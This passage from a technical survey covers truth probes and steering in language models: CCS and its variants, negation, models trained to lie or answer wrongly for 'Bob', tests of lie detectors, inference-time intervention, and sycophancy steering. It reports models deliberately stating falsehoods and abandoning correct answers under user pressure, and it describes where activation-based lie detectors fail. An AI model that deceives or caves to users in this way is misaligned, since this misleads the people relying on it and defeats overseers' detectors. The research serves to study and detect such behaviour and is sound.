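$$\lambda = 2\sum_i \left(v^\top \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+)\right)\left(v^\top \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)\right)$$

Each product is negative when the two halves of a pair have opposite signs, so the best direction has the most negative $\lambda$. The method keeps PCA's consistency term, $-2E[XY]$, but drops the two terms that increase with variance alone. Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing by the variance instead of subtracting it and got similar results.

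Dropping those terms matters for some inputs. When Schouten and Bloem took activations from the full stop after the answer, PCA was 51% accurate on statements about cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while solving the eigenproblem gave 99% and 93%.

The methods are closer in accuracy at the answer token. For each dataset, the table shows the accuracy of 30 CCS runs on Llama-2-7b that differ only in their starting values, alongside the two methods that need no random start.

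| Dataset | Lowest CCS run | Median CCS run | Highest CCS run | PCA | Eigenproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| IMDb | 86% | 87% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| SNLI | 49% | 86% | 90% | 77% | 82% |
| RTE | 46% | 50% | 61% | 49% | 50% |
| COPA | 51% | 55% | 68% | 54% | 53% |

Solving the eigenproblem removes the dependence on a random starting point, but it still does badly on the datasets where CCS does badly. It helps diagnose those failures because it returns a list of directions with a score for each. One direction stands out clearly on Amazon reviews, while on SNLI the scores are spread over many directions, which suggests that the pairs differ in several ways.

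COPA asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another, and two directions stand out on this dataset. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples that scored highest on the leading direction and found that it tracks whether the event is pleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for instance, it separates guests who were gracious from guests who went hungry. The second direction predicts the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Although nobody planted a distraction in COPA, the two options tend to differ in tone as well as plausibility, and tone is more prominent in this model.

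### Twenty accurate directions

Roger tested whether CCS finds the only truth-like direction by running it repeatedly, each time searching only among directions perpendicular to those already found. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained on labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%, and even after 20 rounds the average had fallen only slightly. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that picking out the one that corresponds to the model's beliefs might be hard. Even untrained random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets.

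Burns replied in the comments that these could be 20 versions of the same feature. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions, many planes tilted at different angles will pass between them. The probes' accuracies are consistent with this, since a probe that is 92% accurate and one that is 91% accurate must give the same answer to at least 83% of the questions.

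Another of Roger's results supports Burns. Roger took the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, and removed this direction from the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes then fell to chance. All the information a linear probe could use lay along that one direction, which CCS had only approximated.

So the 20 directions are weak evidence for 20 different features. Their classifications could still differ on unfamiliar questions, which Roger's experiments did not test. CCS also provides no basis for choosing among the directions, which matters more for changing activations than for classifying statements.

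### Negation and common belief

A probe that tracks truth should also classify negated statements correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this on LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta. They first trained probes on simple labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. Depending on the layer, these probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of scientific statements, a subject absent from their training data. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored only 37 to 41%, worse than guessing.

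Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 53–60%. They conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not more widely. CCS did no better in their tests, and in some it found features unrelated to truth.

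Later work may explain the trouble with negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that models represent truth together with polarity, which is whether a statement affirms or denies something. Schouten and Bloem saw the same pattern in Llama-2-7b, using statements that a city is or is not in a certain country. One direction separated true statements from false ones. Another separated statements by whether the claim would be true without the "not", and a third by whether they contained "not".

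In training data without negation, the first two of these properties always coincide, so a probe can rely on either or on a mixture of both. A probe that relies on a mixture fails on statements containing "not". Bürger and colleagues' classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy, so this failure looks fixable.

Levinstein and Herrmann raise a conceptual objection that is harder to answer. They argue that no consistency rule can single out truth, because other properties, such as being commonly believed, obey the same rules. If most people accept a claim, most people reject its negation, so a probe that tracks common belief can be as consistent and as confident as one that tracks truth. The two probes would give the same answers on most test questions.

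Truth and common belief differ on the questions in TruthfulQA. Many people believe that smashing a mirror brings bad luck, and a probe for common belief would mark that answer as true. Steering a model along this direction could make imitative falsehoods more frequent. More negated sentences in the training data wouldn't separate the two. The researcher needs examples where popular opinion is known to be wrong, which brings back the human labels that CCS was supposed to avoid.

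### Removing distractions before the search

Some of the failures can be fixed without labels. Laurito and colleagues average the two activations of each pair, which cancels most of what differs between the halves, including truth, and keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana". They group pairs with similar averages and centre the activations within each group instead of across the whole dataset. Within the "Banana" group, the word affects every pair in the same way, so centring removes its effect.

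On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% on reviews with random words and from 56% to 77% on reviews with Alice's stated opinion. PCA improved from 51% to 81% on the random words but only from 68% to 69% on Alice's opinion. Probes trained with labels reached 94% on the random words and 85% on Alice's opinion. The method did not change the effect of Professor Smith, and Laurito and colleagues say that it does not separate a model's knowledge from what the model attributes to a simulated character.

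Centring still goes wrong when "Yes" and "No" are not right equally often. Suppose "Yes" is right for a share $f$ of the questions, and the true half of a pair lies, on average, a distance $d$ further along the truth direction than the false half. The average "Yes" text then lies $(2f - 1)\,d$ further towards truth than the average "No" text, and centring subtracts this difference from every pair.

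With $f = 0.8$, the shift is $0.6\,d$. It reverses the two halves of any question whose right answer is "Yes" if they lie less than $0.6\,d$ apart. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* illustrates this with a toy dataset in which "Yes" is right a third of the time. A third of the pairs flip, so even a probe that points exactly along the truth direction is only 67% accurate.

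The same arithmetic should apply within each of Laurito and colleagues' groups, so "Yes" would have to be the right answer for about half the pairs in each group. They allowed groups as small as five pairs, which cannot be divided equally between "Yes" and "No" answers.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence that truth can stay readable while a model answers falsely, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained open models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the models accept a sum whose first digit is one too high when the prompt contains "Bob". They used eight base models and 12 datasets to produce 96 "quirky" models.

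Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe on how well it ranked true answers above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and calculated how much of the gap in score between untruthful and truthful contexts it recovered. The best labelled probe recovered 89%. When they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best one recovered 75%, scoring 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Bob's name never appeared in the probes' training prompts, but their outputs mostly matched the right answer where the model gave Bob's.

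In the same hard test, CCS recovered 54%, but it rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers, whereas labelled probes on later layers sometimes did. How well CCS worked on Bob's prompts depended mainly on how well it had worked on Alice's. This is somewhat reassuring after the Chinchilla results, where so many probes predicted the character's opinion.

But Mallen and colleagues also used CCS as its inventors intended, fitting it to all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. The share it recovered then dropped to 15%. The method's appeal was that it could learn from unlabelled data, but here the extra data made it worse.

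More recent tests are less encouraging for probes of any kind. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to state the opposite of what they believe, and verified those beliefs using the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Detectors that use activations did better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. A detector that uses the written reasoning did better on these, at 82%, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. The knowledge that Mallen and colleagues recovered from quirky models may therefore be easier to detect than that of a model with a more elaborate reason to say something false.

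von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, return to simulated characters with current models. They had Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's Gemma models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, among them a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. They kept only questions that the models answer correctly when they aren't playing a role. Many of the eight probes they took from earlier work failed to flag the characters' false statements. The failures were worst when the true and the false answer both appeared under the same character's instructions, so that the probe could not go by the instructions alone.

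To find out what the probes tracked instead, von Klinski and colleagues built tests that separate truth from other properties. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Other tests make the false answer the more likely continuation, or attribute a false belief to the character. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A simple linear probe passed them all after the researchers trained it on elementary facts that included answers that conflicted with the instructions.

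Properties other than truth, such as obeying an instruction or being the likelier continuation, can also be consistent in the sense of CCS, meaning that if one half of a pair has the property, the other half lacks it. With labels, a researcher who suspects that a probe has found one of these properties can add examples that separate it from truth. CCS doesn't allow this correction, since its loss is equally low for truth and for the other property.

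### What comes before the statement

The original argument treats truth as a property of a statement on its own, but in practice a model processes a statement after other text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how that text changes a probe's output in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They put a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before a hypothesis such as "The children are wet". If the probe measures something like a belief, its output should rise when the premise supports the hypothesis, fall when the premise contradicts it, and stay the same when the premise is irrelevant.

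Adding a premise moved the probe outputs in the expected direction. On school science questions with Llama-2-7b, a probe trained on labelled examples with premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 without a premise, 0.92 after a supporting premise and 0.10 after a contradicting one.

Irrelevant text also changed the outputs of probes trained on statements without premises. An unrelated premise, or one made of random characters, often shifted the probability about as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error for the better probes but did not remove it. Most truth probes are trained on isolated statements, so their outputs in the middle of a long prompt may be unreliable.

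A truth direction should depend somewhat on context. A model that answers from a document should treat the document's claims as relevant, and a direction that ignored them would be useless against hallucinations that contradict the prompt. Schouten and colleagues also found that the direction plays some part in how the model draws inferences. In Llama-2-13b, they moved the activations of a premise towards "false" along a truth direction, and the probe's probability for a hypothesis supported by that premise fell by up to about ten percentage points. However, they measured this change with the probe, not in the model's written answers.

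## Directions that read truth and directions that change answers

A probe's weights and a steering vector are lists of numbers in the same space, so a researcher who has found a truth direction with a probe can simply add it to the activations. But a direction that classifies statements well may be a poor one to push along. Schouten and Bloem define the two uses separately. Let $\mathbf{x}_i^+$ and $\mathbf{x}_i^-$ be the centred activations of the two halves of contrast pair $i$. A separating direction $\mathbf{n}$ satisfies

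$$\mathrm{sgn}(\mathbf{n}^\top \mathbf{x}_i^+) = -\,\mathrm{sgn}(\mathbf{n}^\top \mathbf{x}_i^-) \quad \text{for every } i$$

where sgn gives the sign of a number. The two halves fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and $\mathbf{n}$ is perpendicular to that boundary. A translation direction $\mathbf{t}$ satisfies

$$\mathbf{x}_i^+ = \mathbf{x}_i^- + a_i \mathbf{t} \quad \text{for every } i$$

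where $a_i$ is a number that can differ between pairs. Moving one half along $\mathbf{t}$ by the right amount turns it into the other half.

Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, fits a separating direction, and so does CCS. The CCS consistency loss is zero when $\theta^\top \mathbf{x}_i^+ = -\theta^\top \mathbf{x}_i^-$, which puts the two halves of a contrast pair at equal distances on opposite sides of the boundary. The loss does not require the line between them to be parallel to $\theta$.

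The two directions coincide if everything else that varies between texts lies at right angles to $\mathbf{t}$. Models must fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so this condition is unlikely to hold exactly.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. A text's activation starts at (1, 0) if the text is true and (−1, 0) if it is false, and the text's topic adds some multiple $c$ of (1, 1). The true and false texts in a pair share a topic, so their activations are $(1 + c,\ c)$ and $(-1 + c,\ c)$.

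The direction (1, −1) classifies these texts best. It subtracts the second number from the first, which gives 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one, whatever the topic. The direction (1, 0) uses only the first number, which depends on both truth and topic. If $c$ follows a standard normal distribution, (1, 0) classifies 84% of the texts correctly.

For steering, (1, 0) is the better choice. Subtracting the false half of a pair from the true half always gives (2, 0), so (1, 0) is the translation direction. Subtracting the average of the false texts from the average of the true ones also gives (2, 0), because the topics cancel. The mean-difference direction is therefore the same as the translation direction, although it is the worse classifier.

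A false text with $c = 0$ is at (−1, 0). Steering it toward truth by adding (2, 0) moves it to (1, 0), the position of a true text on the same topic. Adding (1, −1) instead moves it to (0, −1), the position of a true text with $c = -1$, so the topic changes too. The best classifier gives both results a score of 1. Pushing harder along (1, −1) changes the topic further. In a real model, a separating direction may include components that cancel hundreds of such features, and steering along it changes all of them.

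If topic lay along (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the direction (1, 0) would work both for reading truth and for changing answers. The mean difference would also be wrong if the true texts had a higher average $c$ than the false ones, because the topics would no longer cancel and the difference would contain some of (1, 1).

### The comparison on LLaMA-7B

Li and colleagues faced this choice when they designed ITI. They compared several directions on LLaMA-7B, shifting only the attention heads whose activations best predicted truth, and tuned the strength of each direction separately. The table gives the results on TruthfulQA, with strength in standard deviations along the direction. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the shift changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text and is zero when they are unchanged.

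| Direction | Best strength | True\*informative | Multiple choice | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

Steering along the mean difference raised the score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe weights and 2.9 for the CCS direction. A random direction barely changed the score even at 20 standard deviations, so arbitrary disturbance of the model does not explain the gains.

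The mean difference also changed the model most, with more than four times the KL divergence of the probe weights. Part of its lead may come from being applied more strongly. For small shifts, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, so a KL of 0.27 corresponds to a shift about twice as strong as one of 0.06. As a rough estimate, if the gain in score is proportional to strength, the mean difference would gain about 5.6 points at a KL of 0.06, not far above the 4.3 for the probe weights. But the probe weights could not have caught up by being applied more strongly, because the search had already found their best strength. The mean difference has a real advantage in that it could be applied more strongly before the answers got worse.

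Equal strengths can also correspond to different distances along different directions. In the two-dimensional example, one standard deviation is twice as long along (1, 0) as along (1, −1), because topic adds to the spread only along (1, 0).

The comparison is also noisier than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues call the results "quite stable" and report a standard deviation of 0.05 over five runs for the mean difference. This must be a fraction rather than a percentage, since changing one answer among the 817 questions moves the score by 0.12 percentage points. The standard deviation is therefore five points, and the mean difference leads the probe weights by 7.5.

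A high probe output does not guarantee a good answer. Adding the probe weights gave a weak result, even though it is the most direct way to raise the probe's output. Li and colleagues note that it amounts to one step of gradient ascent on the predicted probability of truth. *RAPTOR* (2026), which introduces a method for fitting probes, reports experiments that pushed activations until the probe's output was about 0.9999 or 0.0001. The pushes nearly always reached that target, though some had to be very large, and judging the resulting text required a separate evaluation.

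### What ITI took from CCS

Li and colleagues write that they follow CCS in eliciting latent knowledge directly from activations, but their method, ITI, differs in most other ways. They use labelled answers and define truth as TruthfulQA's labels do, as literal truth about the world. They then change the activations to test whether the directions affect what the model writes. The final method uses neither CCS loss, and it beat the CCS direction, one of the baselines.

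That baseline tested CCS under unfavorable conditions. Li and colleagues formed pairs by sampling one truthful and one false answer to each question, then used labels again to decide which end of the direction was true. Unlike the halves of an original contrast pair, these answers are separate sentences, such as "nothing happens" and "you will have seven years of bad luck". They differ in wording and length as well as truth, so the direction CCS found could reflect any of these differences.

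The result also does not rule out steering without labels. In the two-dimensional example, principal component analysis of the differences within pairs would return exactly (1, 0) without using labels. Li and colleagues did not include this method, but they suspected that unsupervised methods could find their directions.

Schouten and colleagues later replaced the CCS loss with one that requires the two halves of a contrast pair to be mirror images across the boundary. The line between mirror images is perpendicular to the mirror, so this loss favours a direction that both separates the two halves and moves one onto the other. In Llama-2-13b, shifting premises along this direction, which was found without labels, changed the probe's output for the hypothesis more than an equally large shift along the logistic regression direction. Shifting them along the mean difference also had a larger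 effect than logistic regression. The CCS direction may therefore be weak more because of its loss than because it is found without labels.

### Causal tests on simple statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied the mean difference more systematically in Llama-2 models, using plain statements in place of trick questions. Some were about which country a city is in, others about which of two numbers is larger or what a Spanish word means. They explain the problem with logistic regression much as the two-dimensional example does: if another feature is not perpendicular to truth, the fitted direction tilts to avoid it. They therefore use the mean difference $\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}$ itself for steering and add the tilt only for classifying data like the training data:

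$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{x}\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the activations vary among the true statements and among the false ones. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions where the activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth.

To find out where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replacing one activation at a time with the corresponding one from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing activations at the end of the statement, around the full stop, made the model more likely to call it true. The model has processed the whole statement by that point, so these activations could encode whether the model classifies it as true.

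The main experiment shifts those activations. The model sees two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE and must label a third. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over statements. The effect on false statements is

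$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the shift changed nothing. A value of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. For true statements, the direction is subtracted instead, and a value of 1 means that the model labelled them FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

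The results below use directions fitted on statements about cities and their negations, so the Spanish translations were new to them.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

All three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy would not have predicted the gap in the 13B model. The table also indicates that side effects are not the whole explanation. If the later layers used the logistic regression direction to distinguish true statements from false ones, a shift that fully reverses the probe's classification should also reverse the model's output. In the 13B model, the shift moved the output only a third to a half of the way.

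The mean difference had a smaller advantage in the 70B model. It still did best at making the model label false statements as true, but every direction made the model label true statements as false. Even the better result is indirect evidence about hallucination, since the model was labelling a statement rather than writing an answer.

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reproduced the mean-difference result for the 13B model, obtaining 0.88 and 0.98 compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97. This confirms the measurement but does not extend it to other models.

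When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" statements, the resulting probes classified Spanish translations more accurately, but the effect of the mean difference on false statements in the 13B model fell from 0.71 to 0.26, which they could not explain.

They also took a mean difference from text unrelated to truth, comparing passages that ended in a likely word with passages that ended in an unlikely one. As a classifier, this direction did worse than chance on some datasets. As a steering vector in the 13B model, it had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, nearly as much as the truth directions. In the Spanish test, true statements are also almost always the more probable text, with a correlation of 0.95. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate making a statement seem true from making it seem likely. This distinction matters for a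 model that repeats popular misconceptions, which can be likely text even though they are false.

### Directions compared at equal side effects

Neither Li and colleagues nor Marks and Tegmark compared directions at the same cost to the model's other behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did so with three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used a series of directions that runs from a classifier to the mean difference $\Delta\mu$:

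$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Here $\Sigma$ is again the variation within each class, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ controls how far the direction tilts away from irrelevant variation. A small $\lambda$ tilts it strongly, and a very large one gives the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, the direction moves from (1, −1) to (1, 0) as $\lambda$ grows. Setting $\lambda$ to the average variance per dimension gives (2, −1), which classifies 98% of the texts correctly.

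Sadeghi and Becker tested each direction on TruthfulQA at a strength that produced the same small KL divergence on neutral sentences. They measured how much the probability of the true answer rose relative to the best false one. The directions that best classified answers as true or false lay near the average variance, where a random true answer scored above a random false one 96 to 97% of the time. The directions that steered best lay much closer to the mean difference, though none clearly beat it. The direction at the average variance had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect.

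A simple calculation predicts most of this. Suppose that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects the answer. Then

$$\frac{\text{effect of } w_\lambda}{\text{effect of } \Delta\mu} \approx \frac{\text{strength allowed for } w_\lambda}{\text{strength allowed for } \Delta\mu} \times \cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu)$$

The cosine between a good classifier's direction and the mean difference was at most 0.46, and the KL limit allowed a push along the classifier's direction at most 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference. For truthfulness, the formula fits Llama and Qwen fairly well but underestimates the effect of the classifier's direction in Gemma.

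*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) offers a reason why the mean difference can be relatively clean. Adding a vector raises the scores of some tokens more than others. If the tokens that express the intended concept gain the most, probability moves between the relevant alternatives and not to unrelated words. The mean difference often meets this condition.

The advantage depends on the prompt, however. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test without the instruction that had preceded the questions. In Gemma, the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect, and the direction at the average variance now steered 1.3 times as strongly. Their shifts were also tiny, with a KL divergence of about 0.002 compared with 0.27 in the ITI experiment. Making the true answer more probable does not necessarily change what the model writes. The safest course is to follow their advice and check how well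 a probe direction steers before using it to steer.

### One truth direction or several

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes fitted on different tasks mostly point in very different directions and fail on each other's data. This calls into question the assumption, made in the comparison so far, that there is one truth direction.

Two tasks can have perpendicular probes and still share a translation direction. Suppose that in a second task, topic lies along (1, −1) instead of (1, 1), while truth stays where it was. The best separating direction changes from (1, −1) to (1, 1), and the old probe is only 69% accurate on the new task, but the translation direction is (1, 0) in both. Perpendicular probes may therefore differ only because the irrelevant variation they have to exclude, such as topic, differs between tasks. This example does not establish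 that real tasks share a translation direction.

The truth direction also changes with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe to simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified those statements almost perfectly but ranked false negations of them above true ones. From the middle layers on, they handled both. A shift towards "true" in an early layer could therefore push a negated statement the wrong way. Truth became readable only in later layers for arithmetic, so a layer that works for statements about cities may be too early.

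In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialized truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted on any one of five domains (facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. None of these probes did much better than chance at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, but a probe fitted on all the datasets together could detect this too.

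Ying and colleagues steered with both kinds of direction. Specialized directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly lowered it. Both kinds came from classifiers, like the probe weights that steered badly in ITI. That may be why the general direction steered badly, but the specialized ones still worked. A direction fitted on TruthfulQA may therefore help with common misconceptions and do little for other kinds of hallucination.

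## Inference-time intervention: choosing heads and shifting them

Steering a model requires choosing where to intervene as well as a direction. Li and colleagues developed ITI on LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. ITI shifts only a small share of these heads.

### Ranking the heads

TruthfulQA has several true and several false reference answers for each question. When the question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the true answers include "Nothing happens" and the false ones include "You get sick". Li and colleagues paired each answer with its question, which gave them 5,918 labelled pairs, about seven per question. They ran every pair through the model and recorded the activation of each head at the last token.

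They then fitted one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested each probe on the rest. The best probe classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly, while many other probes did little better than guessing. ITI ranks the heads by this accuracy and keeps the top $K$.

The ranking is imprecise. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a public notebook that applies the method to the same model, has a different head at the top, with 79.7% accuracy. The next nine heads all lie between 76.2% and 77.2%. A test on a fifth of the pairs, about 1,200, has a sampling error of a little over one percentage point, so the order of these heads is partly luck. A probe could also reach 56% accuracy by labelling every answer false, because 56% of the answers in IBM's data are false.

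### The size of the shift

The probes only choose the heads. For the direction, ITI uses the mean difference, which had steered better than the probe weights. While the model writes its answer, the attention step becomes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\left(\mathrm{Att}_l^h\!\left(P_l^h x_l\right) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right)$$

Here $\theta_l^h$ is the mean difference for head $h$ in layer $l$, rescaled to length one, or zero if the head is outside the top $K$. The number $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, included because activations vary more in some heads than in others. The strength $\alpha$ is the same for all heads. If $\sigma_l^h$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 15, ITI moves the activation 3 units along $\theta_l^h$ at every token the model generates.

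Li and colleagues searched for the best values of $K$ and $\alpha$ by experiment because no theory gives them. For LLaMA-7B they settled on $K = 48$, which is 4.7% of the model's heads, and $\alpha = 15$. Each head's activation has 128 numbers, so ITI changes 6,144 numbers per token.

Within those heads, however, the shift is very large. If the positions of true and false answers along a direction follow two equally wide bell curves, a probe accuracy of 83.3% means that their averages are about 1.4 standard deviations apart, and the gap is smaller in the other heads. ITI's shift of 15 standard deviations is more than ten times that gap, so it moves activations far past those of true answers, to a region the head would probably never reach by itself. Marks and Tegmark, by contrast, scaled their shift to move the average false statement to the average true one.

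If a head's activation varied equally in all 128 dimensions, its typical distance from the average would be $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11, standard deviations, and ITI's shift would be longer than that. The model presumably still works because ITI doesn't modify the other 976 heads or any of the feedforward networks.

ITI also assumes that its directions work under conditions different from those in which they were measured. Li and colleagues measured them at the end of complete answers, but ITI applies them from the first token of the answer, when the model has not yet written anything true or false. They also measured them in the unsteered model. Once ITI has shifted a head in layer 12, a selected head in layer 17 receives an input unlike those used to find its direction. Only an evaluation of the steered answers can show whether the directions still work.

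### A constant added to each layer

The term that ITI adds does not contain $x_l$. Multiplying out the bracket therefore separates it from everything that depends on the text:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\,\mathrm{Att}_l^h\!\left(P_l^h x_l\right) + \mathrm{Bias}_l, \qquad \mathrm{Bias}_l = \alpha\sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h$$

A developer can compute $\mathrm{Bias}_l$ in advance, once for each layer, and save it with the model's weights. The result is an ordinary model that runs at practically the same speed as the original. likenneth's *honest_llama*, the public code for ITI, includes several such models. For the chat version of Llama-2-7b, the whole intervention fits in a file of about 0.14 megabytes.

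A saved bias does not reproduce the original method exactly, because it also acts while the model processes the question. The original method shifts activations only at tokens after the prompt. The answer attends to the question's activations, so the two versions can produce different text. For a closer match, likenneth suggests applying the bias only to tokens after the prompt.

Because the bias is constant, every question gets the same shift, whatever its topic and whether or not the model was about to answer correctly. On the multiple-choice track, IBM found that ITI raised LLaMA-7B's overall score from 27.5% to 34.0%. The score rose from 27% to 73% on questions about superstitions, but fell from 47% to 7% on questions that invite the model to confuse two places. Each of these categories has only about 15 to 20 questions. IBM had also used 797 of the 817 questions to fit the method, so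 the overall gain looks better than it would on new questions. This overlap makes the fall more striking, since ITI did worse even on questions whose right answers had helped to determine the shift.

### How many heads, and how much data

Li and colleagues compared selecting heads with two alternatives on LLaMA-7B. Without steering, the model's true\*informative score was 30.5%. Shifting all 1,024 heads raised it to 35.4%, shifting selected coordinates (single numbers within the activations) raised it to 39.2%, and shifting selected whole heads raised it to 42.3%. Each variant used its own best strength, ranging from 5 to 20 standard deviations.

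Selecting heads beat selecting coordinates by only about three points, less than the five-point standard deviation between runs that Li and colleagues report for the method. It beat shifting everything by about seven points, a more believable difference. Shifting everything still gave some of the benefit.

Whether ITI helps depends on how many heads it shifts. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied this number in the chat version of Llama-2-7b and scored the model on multiple choice. The unsteered model got 28.5%. ITI raised the score to 31.4% with ten heads, but lowered it to 27.3% with one, 25.2% with a hundred and 17.8% with all of them.

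ITI needs little data compared with methods that retrain a model. Li and colleagues report that it needs a few hundred examples, and in one test as few as 40 samples were enough to find useful directions. This is plausible because each direction is the difference between two averages. The choice of heads may be more sensitive to the amount of data. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Zhan and colleagues report that halving the training data hurt ITI much more than it hurt their own method, which selects heads differently.

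### Whether a head that predicts truth controls it

ITI's selection rule assumes that the heads whose activations best predict truth are also the best ones to shift. *IDEEA* (2026), a steering method that keeps this rule, justifies it by explaining that when a head's probe does no better than chance, the measured direction is mostly noise, and adding noise makes the model's answers worse. This is a good reason to leave the worst heads alone but a weaker one for choosing the best, because a head may carry information about truth that later layers never use.

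A study of sycophancy shows that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well steering with it works. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answer TruthfulQA questions, then followed up with a user message saying the answer didn't seem right and asking whether the model was sure. Without steering, Gemma abandoned 41% of its correct answers and Llama 52%. The researchers trained probes to detect this behaviour in individual attention heads, the outputs of feedforward networks and the residual stream, then steered against the probe's direction in each.

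In the table, "accuracy" is the share of questions the model answers correctly after the challenge, and "abandoned" is the share of initially correct answers it replaces with wrong ones.

| What the researchers shifted | Gemma, accuracy | Gemma, abandoned | Llama, accuracy | Llama, abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.6% | 40.7% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 53.6% | 34.4% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
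| Feedforward networks | 39.6% | 43.9% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 46.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 42.7% | 45.1% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Feedforward networks, random direction | 45.1% | 42.6% | 42.0% | 44.7% |

In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, but steering there left the rate of abandoned answers almost unchanged. In Llama, steering the residual stream or the feedforward networks reduced the rate, but steering along random directions reduced it about as much. Only steering the attention heads gave a clear improvement in both models.

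The very high probe accuracy may come partly from the models' wording. When the models gave in, they tended to write phrases such as "My apologies", which a probe can detect without capturing anything about why the model gave in. Genadi and colleagues suggest that heads are better targets because they carry information between tokens. The heads with the most accurate probes attended especially to the user's objection and the model's own apology, and steering these heads may weaken the influence of that text.

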